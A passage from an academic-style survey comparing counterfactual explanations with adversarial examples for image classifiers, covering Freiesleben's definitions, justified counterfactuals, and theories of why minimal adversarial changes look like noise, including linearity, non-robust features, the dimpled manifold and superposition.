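These cases count only against a rule about the *inputs*, so a definition could still use a rule about the *change*. A single pixel in a handwritten 5 means nothing, but a reader sees at once when a group of changed pixels closes the lower loop and turns it into a 6. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) treats this as the key difference, since attacks on undefended models often result in imperceptible noise, while an explanation needs a semantically meaningful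 change. This describes the usual results well, but it is incomplete as a definition because it doesn't specify who has to find the change meaningful and doesn't cover attacks whose effects people can see.

### Different aims

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review by Verma and colleagues, says that the optimisation problems are similar but the terms are "not interchangeable" because the desired solutions differ. An attacker usually wants a change that nobody notices, and often pushes the input far past the decision boundary so that the classifier is confidently wrong. Someone who wants an explanation prefers a change that affects few features, keeps the input realistic and could be carried out by a person. The review notes that one-pixel attacks are an exception, since they also change very little. The thesis *Explaining Predictions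 from Machine Learning Models* (2022) says the main difference is intent, since adversarial examples are meant to fool the model and counterfactual examples to explain it.

Freiesleben replies that these aims overlap. An attacker may want realistic images because they are harder to detect, and an applicant may ask for an explanation in order to deceive the bank, and would then need a change the bank won't notice. He also holds that a definition should be objective and independent of anyone's intentions. This is convincing for the altered image, since a file doesn't change when an attacker passes it to an engineer who is looking for faults, but less so for an explanation, which one person gives to another for a purpose.

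### Counterfactuals connected to the training data

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that doesn't require judging meaning or intent. A classifier has to label every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, so it can form small regions where no known case supports its label. A doctor given an explanation based on such a region learns nothing about real patients and may be dangerously misled.

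They call a counterfactual $e$ justified if the training data contain an instance $a$ that the classifier correctly assigns to the same class, and if a continuous path $h$ leads from $a$ to $e$ without leaving that class:

$$h(0) = a, \quad h(1) = e, \quad f(h(t)) = f(e) \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,1]$$

In practice they replace the path with a chain of sampled points, each close to the next and all with the same label. On small tabular data sets, 29% to 81% of the inputs they studied had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, depending on the data and the classifier. They then tested three existing counterfactual methods on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods returned justified counterfactuals in 63% to 100% of cases.

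For images, this test appears to exclude very little. Laugel and colleagues report that adversarial examples seem to count as justified in their ongoing experiments. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, had already found evidence for this with CaffeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs. They paired a photograph from one class with an adversarial image, a picture of something else that they had altered until it received the same label. They then looked for a path between the two images along which the label stayed the same, starting with a straight line. If the line's midpoint had a different label, they made the smallest change to it that restored the label, then repeated the procedure on each half. They found a path for every one of 1,000 pairs. The procedure also worked when the altered image had started as random noise.

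Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) found further evidence for this in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They linked images with the same label into closed loops and tried to fill each loop with a surface of images that kept the label. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, using six classifiers. They checked the labels only at sampled points, and the images on the surfaces don't have to look realistic, but the result suggests that a class usually forms one large region without holes, even in a network that tiny changes can fool. If so, almost any adversarial image is connected, through images with the same label, to real images of the class it is mistaken for.

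The test can also fail for tabular data. If the score is linear, all the inputs on one side of the boundary form a single region. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression therefore has no unjustified counterfactuals, so even the loan application with the extra pets would pass the test.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) add a requirement of proximity in their workshop paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. They measure the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training instance of the new class, and divide it by the distance from that instance to its own nearest neighbour in the class. In one example from a data set of iris flowers, one method's counterfactual scored 0.82, while another's scored 12.98 and was far from any known flower of its class. This measure could in principle flag an altered photograph of a dog that a classifier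 labels "ostrich", since the alteration brings the photograph no nearer to real ostriches. But it would need a distance measure that places ostriches closer to each other than to dogs, and pixel distances are not reliable enough for that.

### Freiesleben's definitions

According to Freiesleben, earlier proposals failed because they used the shared optimisation problem as the definition of both concepts. The version of his paper in *Minds and Machines* (2022) defines each concept separately and distinguishes an altered input from its presentation to a person. The classifier $f$, the original input $x$ and the distance $d$ are fixed throughout.

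| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Alternative | An input $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$ |
| ε-alternative | An alternative with $d(x', x) < \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon > 0$ |
| Counterfactual | An input $c_x$ for which $d(c_x, x)$ is minimal subject to $f(c_x) \neq f(x)$ |
| Misclassified | $f(x') \neq y_{x',\text{true}}$, where $y_{x',\text{true}}$ is the true label of $x'$ |
| Adversarial | An ε-alternative that is misclassified |
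| Contrastive explanation | A presentation of an alternative, in contrast to $x$, that is understandable to a human agent |
| Counterfactual explanation | A presentation of a counterfactual that is understandable to a human agent |
| Adversarial example | The depiction of an adversarial |

A counterfactual is a closest input with a different prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but it can lie anywhere within a distance ε of the original input, a limit that depends on what the attacker needs. Some inputs are both, but neither group contains the other. *Counterfactual Training* describes Freiesleben's adversarial examples as the counterfactual explanations that achieve misclassification. This is a fair summary of his main idea, but his definitions also allow adversarial examples that are not the closest inputs with a different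 prediction.

The main argument for these definitions uses a perfect classifier, one that gives the true label to every image that has one. One can still search for the closest input with a different prediction, which for a handwritten 3 might be a similar-looking 9. But no altered image can fool this classifier, because it is never wrong. It therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts must differ.

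A defender of Browne and Swift could answer that their formal definition of an adversarial example requires only a different prediction, so the 9 would qualify and Freiesleben's argument assumes its conclusion. But Freiesleben's view fits ordinary usage better. People don't ordinarily call a correctly recognised 9 an attack, and Browne and Swift themselves describe adversarial examples as inputs that the network misclassifies.

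The example of the 9 is slightly oversimplified, though. The classifier is perfect only on images that have a true label. People would disagree about some shapes between a clear 3 and a clear 9, and the classifier could give these any label. The closest image that changes the classifier's label is therefore more likely to be one of these disputed shapes than a clear 9. The argument still holds, because a disputed shape has no true label for the classifier to get wrong, but the resulting counterfactual might not explain much.

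Freiesleben considers closeness the less important of the two differences. He requires it of counterfactuals because a more distant alternative can suggest false causes. Suppose a woman is refused a loan but would get it with a higher salary. A man with that salary would get it too, but comparing her with him makes it look as if her gender had counted against her. Attackers have no such reason to stay as close as possible, and adversarial examples further from the decision boundary often fool other models more reliably.

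This requirement conflicts with the aim of staying near known cases. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) reports that existing methods could reduce the risk of unjustified counterfactuals by giving less local explanations, which are further from the original.

### Testing the definitions on images

The table applies the definitions to four altered images.

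| Altered image and new prediction | Counterfactual? | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|
| A cat with faint noise, the closest flip, labelled "dog" | Yes | Yes, if within ε |
| A portrait with visibly blond hair, labelled "blond", although a noisy copy with the same label is closer | No | No |
| A cow whose grassy background has become sand, labelled "camel" | Only if no closer flip exists | Yes, if ε is large enough |
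| A digit that people can't agree on, the closest flip of a 3, labelled "8" | Yes | No |

The noisy cat is the typical result of an attack on a standard classifier, and it satisfies both definitions. Only the clause requiring a presentation that a human agent can understand could stop it from being a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben says that images can be presented simply by displaying them. If the viewer only has to recognise the picture, the noisy cat passes, because anyone can see that it is a cat. The clause excludes it only if the viewer must understand what changed and how this could matter to the label.

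That stricter reading returns to Browne and Swift's point, but attaches the meaning to the change. Freiesleben agrees with them that the difference is semantic, but his definitions express this through the true label, which doesn't help here. Adding "correctly classified" to the definition of a counterfactual would exclude the noisy cat, but also some useful explanations.

Many researchers use the words differently from Freiesleben. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) say that standard gradient-based methods tend to produce adversarial examples when applied to images, which they treat as an obstacle to making counterfactuals. By Freiesleben's definition, a method that returned the closest noisy image of a cat would have found a counterfactual and failed only to explain it.

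The blond portrait raises the opposite problem. The visible edit that Dombrowski and colleagues made is presumably further from the original than their noisy copy by any ordinary measure of pixel distance. If so, it isn't the closest image that changes the classification, and therefore isn't a counterfactual. Most images that practical methods produce aren't the closest either, because these methods aim for a high probability of the target class, search only locally or accept only realistic images. A search for a particular target class can also miss a closer image in a third class. In Freiesleben's terms, the resulting images are alternatives, and showing them next to the original gives a contrastive explanation. He allows that they may still be relevant explanations, so the distinction is mostly a matter of names, but the strict definition of a counterfactual fits very little of what the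 field calls one.

A different distance measure could justify keeping the usual name. In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) point out that banning certain changes is equivalent to using a distance that becomes infinite for them. If unrealistic images were infinitely far away, the noisy copy would be excluded, and the visible edit could become the closest image that the classifier labels differently. But then the choice of distance would determine which images are counterfactuals, much as Wachter and colleagues originally proposed, and two researchers with different ideas of realism could disagree about whether the same image is one.

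### A cow on sand

A cow reclassified as a "camel" is the hardest case for definitions that use the true label to separate explanations from adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. Someone replaces the grass behind a cow with sand, without altering the animal, and the prediction changes from "cow" to "camel". The new label is wrong, so the image is an adversarial example if ε allows a change that large. The image is also useful as an explanation, because it shows an engineer that the background can outweigh the animal in the classifier's prediction.

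Engineers look for this kind of information. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses using counterfactual explanations to investigate a model's behaviour, and calls for sets of them that together reveal all the relevant features and decision strategies. If a classifier relies on sand to recognise camels, a set of only correctly labelled camels could miss that reliance, which is the strategy that most needs fixing.

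The case doesn't contradict Freiesleben, whose counterfactuals can have wrong labels. He expects the two fields to have the most to offer each other where people want wrong labels, for example to find bugs or contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues also allow for the case, since they say a counterfactual describes what a system believes, which need not reflect reality. Their example is someone who considers a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even though it isn't a good reason to trust someone. Whether the label is wrong therefore determines whether the classifier was fooled, but not whether the image explains the classifier.

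Freiesleben suggests that causal models might one day replace the true label in the definition. An adversarial example would then be a small change to features that are causally irrelevant to the correct answer but still affect the prediction. This definition fits both the sand and the extra pets examples. Researchers would no longer need to ask people about every altered image, but someone would have to supply the causal model, and Freiesleben doubts whether causal models are suited to describing individual pixels.

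### Images without a true label

The last row of the table shows a limit of the misclassification criterion. Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no true label, either because experts disagree or because the input is unrealistic, and his definition doesn't count these as adversarial. A classifier that confidently labels an ambiguous scrawl "8", or a square of static "ostrich", hasn't misclassified anything in his sense, though an attacker could still exploit either image. For images near the boundary between two classes, whether an image meets the criterion depends on how much disagreement the definition allows, which is a reason to measure human labels instead of assuming them.

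Browne and Swift distinguish a prediction that others can check, such as "this digit is a 6", from a decision about credit or bail that itself determines what happens to someone. They see no truth independent of the decision in the credit and bail cases. Later repayment could serve as the true label for a loan decision, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

Freiesleben also admits that attacks on images achieve misclassification "more or less by accident", and that he has not formalised it himself.

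### Newer definitions

Work since 2023 has not settled on one definition. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts, in principle, any image that changes the classification as a counterfactual explanation, and treats closeness as a measure of its quality. This definition avoids excluding a visibly edited portrait, but it also includes the noisy cat, which would even score highly for closeness.

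*Counterfactual Training* separates the two by how far a search has progressed. While training a classifier, the method repeatedly moves an input towards a target class. It reuses the intermediate results, called "nascent" counterfactuals, as adversarial examples, and treats a result as a "mature" explanation once the target probability passes a chosen threshold. This almost reverses Freiesleben's second criterion, which requires the counterfactual to be as close as possible to the input but lets the adversarial example lie further away. Here, the adversarial examples come from earlier in the search. The split is practical for training, but a nascent counterfactual may not have changed the prediction yet, so it need not be an adversarial example in any of the senses above.

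Leemann and colleagues turn the misclassification criterion into a requirement for good advice. In their example, a bank's model scores each application and a panel of human experts makes the final decision. They treat the experts' decisions as the true labels, while acknowledging that experts are imperfect. An applicant who follows advice based only on the model may get a favorable score but still be refused by the panel. Leemann and colleagues therefore look for "non-adversarial" recourse, meaning changes that alter both the model's prediction and the true label. A higher salary could change both, but extra pets would presumably change only the model's prediction.

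This requirement makes sense for someone who wants a loan, but it would be a mistake for an engineer, because it rules out the cow on sand and every other counterfactual that exposes a fault. In experiments by Leemann and colleagues on common data sets, design choices such as the model and the distance measure often mattered more than whether the algorithm came from research on attacks or on recourse. The recourse was less adversarial when the models were more accurate and more robust.

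Deepfake detectors classify images as real or fake, and a counterfactual for a fake image can never meet the requirement that its new label be correct. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) generates counterfactual images to explain such detectors, and its literature search found only three notable earlier methods for doing so. A counterfactual for a fake portrait is an altered version that the detector labels "real". An altered fake is still a fake, however natural it looks, so the detector has misclassified it. A genuine photograph edited until the detector labels it "fake" has arguably become one, which would make the label correct. Both images could show equally well what the detector looks for.

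## Why the smallest change to an image usually looks like noise

When the classifier is a standard one, a search for the closest image with a different prediction usually returns something like the noisy cat. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of photographs, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose that the score is linear and that the weights have an average size of 0.001, ignoring their signs. Moving one number all the way from 0 to 1 then changes the score by about 0.001, which is practically nothing. But moving every number by 2/255, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by

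$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 1.2$$

If the score was −0.6, it is now 0.6, and the probability of the target class has risen from about 35% to 65%. Each number in the image has changed by only two steps on the 8-bit brightness scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this. Shifting each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average weight. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. They compared this to accidental steganography (steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking picture).

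Random noise of the same size has little effect because most of the contributions cancel. If the weights all have the same size and the shifts have random signs, the typical effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. Here it is about 0.003, 388 times smaller than 1.2. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with randomly shifted pixels, but these still got 86% to 90% of adversarial examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training.

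### When high dimension is not enough

The sum shows how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why the change should look like noise. For a linear score, the best change follows the weights, so it looks like noise only if the weights do. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) constructs a case where the weights don't look like noise. The images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is always random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero for the left half and near one for the right. Following the gradient from an image with a black right half turns that half grey and then white. A person would edit the picture the same way, so the smallest change is meaningful here even though the score is linear and has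 10,000 inputs.

They also dispute the claim that more pixels make a classifier more vulnerable. If an image gets larger but its content stays the same, the ordinary score also grows with $n$, so the attack's relative effect doesn't increase. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the altered digits looked much the same.

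The two arguments apply to different weights. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, its distance from the image $x$ is $|w^\top x| / \|w\|$. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that this distance tends to be small when $w$ points in a random direction, because two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. The weights for the enlarged digits were not random, since they were smooth and followed the strokes of the numbers. High dimension therefore makes tiny changes effective mainly when the weights are mostly unrelated to the visible differences between the classes.

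Researchers can disagree about whether a pattern is noise. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the weights of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s as an image and thought people would not readily connect it with those digits. Tanay and Griffin looked at the same image and saw roughly the average 3 minus the average 7. They add that changes made with this pattern are plainly visible, unlike those that fool deep networks on photographs.

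In many deep networks, the score is a piecewise linear function of the image, with a very large number of pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same piece, as the linear explanation would suggest. They did not, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. However, neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so many small effects could still add up along the path.

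### What each distance produces

The texture of the noise depends on the distance measure. The table shows the smallest changes that raise a linear score by 1.2 for a mid-grey image of 150,528 numbers, each of which can move by at most 0.5. The weights again have an average size of 0.001, but are now drawn at random from a normal distribution.

| Distance | Smallest change | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
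| L-infinity | Every number moves by 2/255 | Even speckle |
| L2 | Every number moves in proportion to its weight, by 1.3/255 on average and about 7/255 at most | Faint, uneven grain |
| L1 | About 600 numbers (0.4%) move by the full 0.5 | Scattered strong dots |
| L0 | The same 600 numbers move by 0.5 | Scattered strong dots |

Minimising L1 and minimising L0 change the same numbers here because every number can change by the same amount. In a photograph, where some pixels are already nearly black or white, minimising L1 changes the numbers with the largest weights, while minimising L0 changes those with the largest product of weight and possible change.

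None of the four changes traces an object, because the classifier's weights don't trace one either. The distance measure determines how the change spreads across the image, and the classifier determines its pattern. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows something similar for a real network, the widely used image classifier VGG-16. In its example, one photograph was altered three times, using L1, L2 and L-infinity. All three copies fooled the network, and a viewer could hardly tell any of them from the original.

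### Measuring distance inside the network

Pixel distances ignore what a picture shows, so researchers have also measured how far a change moves a network's internal features. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, did this with the classifier they were explaining. They suspected that adversarial changes exploit the depth of a network, where each layer can amplify a small disturbance from the layer before. Their method minimises

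$$\left(M(x') - T\right)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \left\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\right\|^2 + \lambda \left\|x' - x\right\|^2$$

Here $M$ is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and $T$ is a negative target, so the first term favours a change of prediction. The middle term penalises changes in the outputs of the chosen layers, where $C^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of layer $l$. Without the middle term, the objective is Wachter's penalised form with a squared L2 distance.

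Adding more and higher layers to the penalty made the change more compact and more concentrated on the object. Each change was turned into a heat map of where the pixels had changed most, and the results with and without the middle term were compared on standard tests.

| Test | What it measures | Pixel distance only | With feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Error in drawing a box around the object (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
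| Deletion | How long the score survives as the highlighted pixels turn grey (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Insertion | How quickly the score recovers as those pixels return to a blurred copy (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pointing | How often the strongest point lies on the object (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% |

A map can score well on localisation and pointing by finding the object, even if the classifier was relying on something else. In one supposed failure, the map for a tricycle highlighted the children next to it, which may be correct if the classifier associates tricycles with children. Deletion and insertion measure the classifier's response, so gains on those metrics are better evidence that the map shows what the classifier uses.

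The changes are still invisible. A viewer can learn from the heat map that the classifier responded to a butterfly and not to the flowers around it, but not how the butterfly would have to differ for the classification to change. Elliott and colleagues think adversarial examples arise partly because the network's layers amplify small changes and partly because many small pixel changes add up. Their penalty limits the amplification, but the pixel changes can still add up.

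A better distance may not solve this. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that distances between network features are a flawed measure of how similar two images look, because images that look identical can have the features of different classes. The method of Elliott and colleagues makes use of this flaw by treating such images as far apart. But the prediction depends on the features, so any search that changes the prediction must change some of them, and it will favor the changes that add least to the distance.

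A distance measure that matched human vision perfectly would make the problem worse. It would assign almost no distance to an invisible change, so a search for the smallest change would select an invisible one whenever it could flip the prediction. The search would return a visible change only if something else ruled out the invisible ones, such as a restriction to realistic images or a classifier that doesn't respond to them.

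### A classifier for which the noise is the right answer

If a classifier responds to patterns people can't see, a change that looks like noise may correctly explain its decision. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier relies on. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which everything can be worked out exactly.

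The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only slightly more than half the time.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, $0.03y$, but its standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average therefore has the wrong sign only if it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction opposite the label. A classifier that uses only this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

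Now an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This shift is small compared with the feature's natural spread of 1, but it changes the mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

No classifier can avoid this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, its accuracy under shifts of $2\eta$ or more is at most

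$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and an accurate classifier has to follow the weak features there. If its total error is 1%, it can be wrong in at most a fifth of those cases. The attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95% of cases, so that they look exactly like the cases where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier follows the weak features there too, so it is right in at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19% of all cases.

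For the averaging classifier, the smallest change that flips a typical prediction moves each weak feature by about 0.03 and leaves $x_1$ alone. This describes the classifier correctly, since the classifier gives $x_1$ no weight. If people could see only $x_1$, they would prefer a counterfactual in which $x_1$ changes sign, but that would be false, because changing $x_1$ has no effect on the prediction.

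### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Real photographs might contain nothing like these weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

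$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if it remains so under the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attack can remove or reverse that agreement. For example, an attack changes the average agreement of each weak feature in Tsipras's model from 0.03 to −0.03.

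To find out whether such features help with real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. They trained a standard classifier in the usual way.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and made a small adversarial change, so that the classifier assigned the image to that class.
3. They gave the altered image the target class as its new label. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but now had the label "cat".
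4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose each target class at random. In another they used a fixed scheme, so that all dogs might become "cats" and all cats "birds". The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a large photograph collection reduced to fewer, broader classes.

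| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed scheme is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible animals would label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. The new networks still recognised many real images, so the small changes must have carried information about the target class that also applies to ordinary images.

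Gabriel Goh found that the altered images in the random version also contain slight traces of robust features that match the new label, and that these traces alone give a small amount of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but it can't account for the fixed scheme's results, because there the robust features point to the wrong class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling design to five collections of medical images and reports that useful non-robust features are common there too. The altered training images would look unchanged but mislabelled to a specialist.

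### Faithful but unreadable

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also criticise methods that make explanations more readable by imposing assumptions about how they should look, because those assumptions hide patterns that the model uses. On this view, adversarial noise accurately reflects what the classifier responds to, but in a form people cannot read.

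The experiment supports this for adversarial changes as a group, but less clearly for any single one. The new networks learned from whole training sets, and each altered image was pushed as far towards its target as the size limit allowed, instead of stopping at the boundary. Some adversarial changes carry no useful information. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. A viewer can't tell by looking at the noise whether it contains a useful pattern or is a bug.

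The smallest change is also only one of many that can alter the prediction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured several adversarial directions for each image and found that the size of the required change rises steadily from one direction to the next, but less than proportionally. Changes with different patterns can therefore be similar in size, and choosing the smallest does not identify the patterns that mattered most for the original prediction.

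Some evidence suggests that non-robust features also affect ordinary predictions. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust classifiers do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard ones. It also reports an objection from 2023 that these features are shortcuts, useful only for networks trained on labelled data. The objection weakens the idea that they are part of what makes a cat a cat. But image classifiers are normally trained on labelled data, so an explanation of one may still have to include the shortcuts.

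### Boundaries that run close to the data

Other researchers attribute the noise to where training places the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin note that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose the variance is 1 in a main direction and one millionth in a faint one. If the boundary's tilt towards the faint direction increases from 9 to 81 degrees, 99.8% of the images keep the same label. But for an image one unit along the main direction, the distance to the boundary drops from 0.99 to 0.16. The smallest change that crosses the boundary is now almost entirely in the faint direction. It is more than 150 times as large as the typical variation of real images in that direction, so it looks unlike anything a viewer has seen before.

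In their experiments with linear classifiers, the boundary leaned most when they did little to prevent overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training images. In that case the noise reflects a defect in training. But a lean can also improve accuracy if the faint direction carries information about the class, and then the classifier is using a non-robust feature. The relabelling results suggest that at least part of deep networks' vulnerability comes from such useful directions.

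Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a similar picture for curved boundaries. They argue that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole data manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Training evaluates the network only on real images, so the network can use the space around the manifold to make separating the classes easier. The shortest path from an image to the boundary is then perpendicular to the manifold. A random unit vector perpendicular to the manifold spreads over all $n$ pixel values, with each entry around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so it looks like static.

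They tested this by using an autoencoder to approximate the manifold, then splitting adversarial changes into a part along the manifold and a part off it. In one example, the attack made a classifier read an 8 as a 2. The part along the manifold was small and began to open the loops of the 8, as a person might to turn it into a 2, but changes of this kind barely affected the classifier's output. The part off the manifold was larger and hard to interpret, and in their examples it almost flipped the prediction by itself.

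Shamir and colleagues offer another explanation of the relabelling experiment. The adversarial changes push all the cats to one side of the manifold and all the other pictures to the opposite side. A new network trained on the shifted images with their new labels bends its boundary back between them, and the result is nearly the same as the original network's boundary. The new network then recognises real cats, although the noise contained no hidden picture of a cat. Shamir and colleagues say this does not necessarily contradict Ilyas and colleagues, and associate the directions off the manifold with non-robust features.

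The two accounts have different consequences for explanation. If non-robust features vary among real images, they can help explain why one photograph got the label "cat" and another did not. If the change is exactly perpendicular to the manifold, real images don't differ in that direction, so it cannot explain a difference between their labels. It would only describe how the classifier behaves on images that nobody would take. The relabelling accuracies fit both accounts. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks favours the account of Ilyas and colleagues. They found that the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for another network. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as their main unsolved problem.

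*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts the dimensions of a class instead of those of the image. It estimates that natural human concepts such as "dog" or "airplane" cover regions of about 20 dimensions, while the regions that networks confidently assign to a concept have orders of magnitude more. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so almost every image a network confidently calls a dog would look like something else to a person. The nearest such image to a photograph of a cat would therefore be very unlikely to look like a dog.

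### Features that share space inside the network

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together, and their small effects add up just as small changes to many pixels do. If a target feature overlaps with 1,000 others by 0.01 each, activating every one of them by 0.1 adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 to the target.

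Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this also explains why the change looks like noise, because the features under attack have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But they could only estimate superposition in ResNet18 indirectly and couldn't control it, so they couldn't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to Ilyas and colleagues', suggesting that adversarial training removes non-robust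 features because they interfere most with its objective.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues made the idea more exact. They used an artificial task in which they could calculate the true label after any change, and predicted the best attack from the overlaps between features. Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attacks (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When the network had enough dimensions to keep its features separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the prediction also altered the true label. Attacks transferred to other networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features alike, and 5% of the time when it didn't.

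This account suggests a less favourable view of noise as an explanation. In one of their examples, an attack that turned a truck into a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". A full list of the attack's effects would include horses and ships, although neither need have played any part in the original prediction. The evidence for this account is weaker in image classifiers than in the artificial task. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16.

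## Counterfactual images from adversarially robust classifiers

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its prediction under small worst-case changes, so the faint noise that changes a standard classifier's prediction mostly has no effect. A search can still change a robust classifier's prediction if it is allowed to alter the image more than the training covered. The resulting images often show recognisable features of the new class, such as a cat's pointed ears or a zebra's stripes.

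These searches usually fix the size of the change and maximise the probability of the target class, instead of looking for the smallest change that works:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log p_t(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

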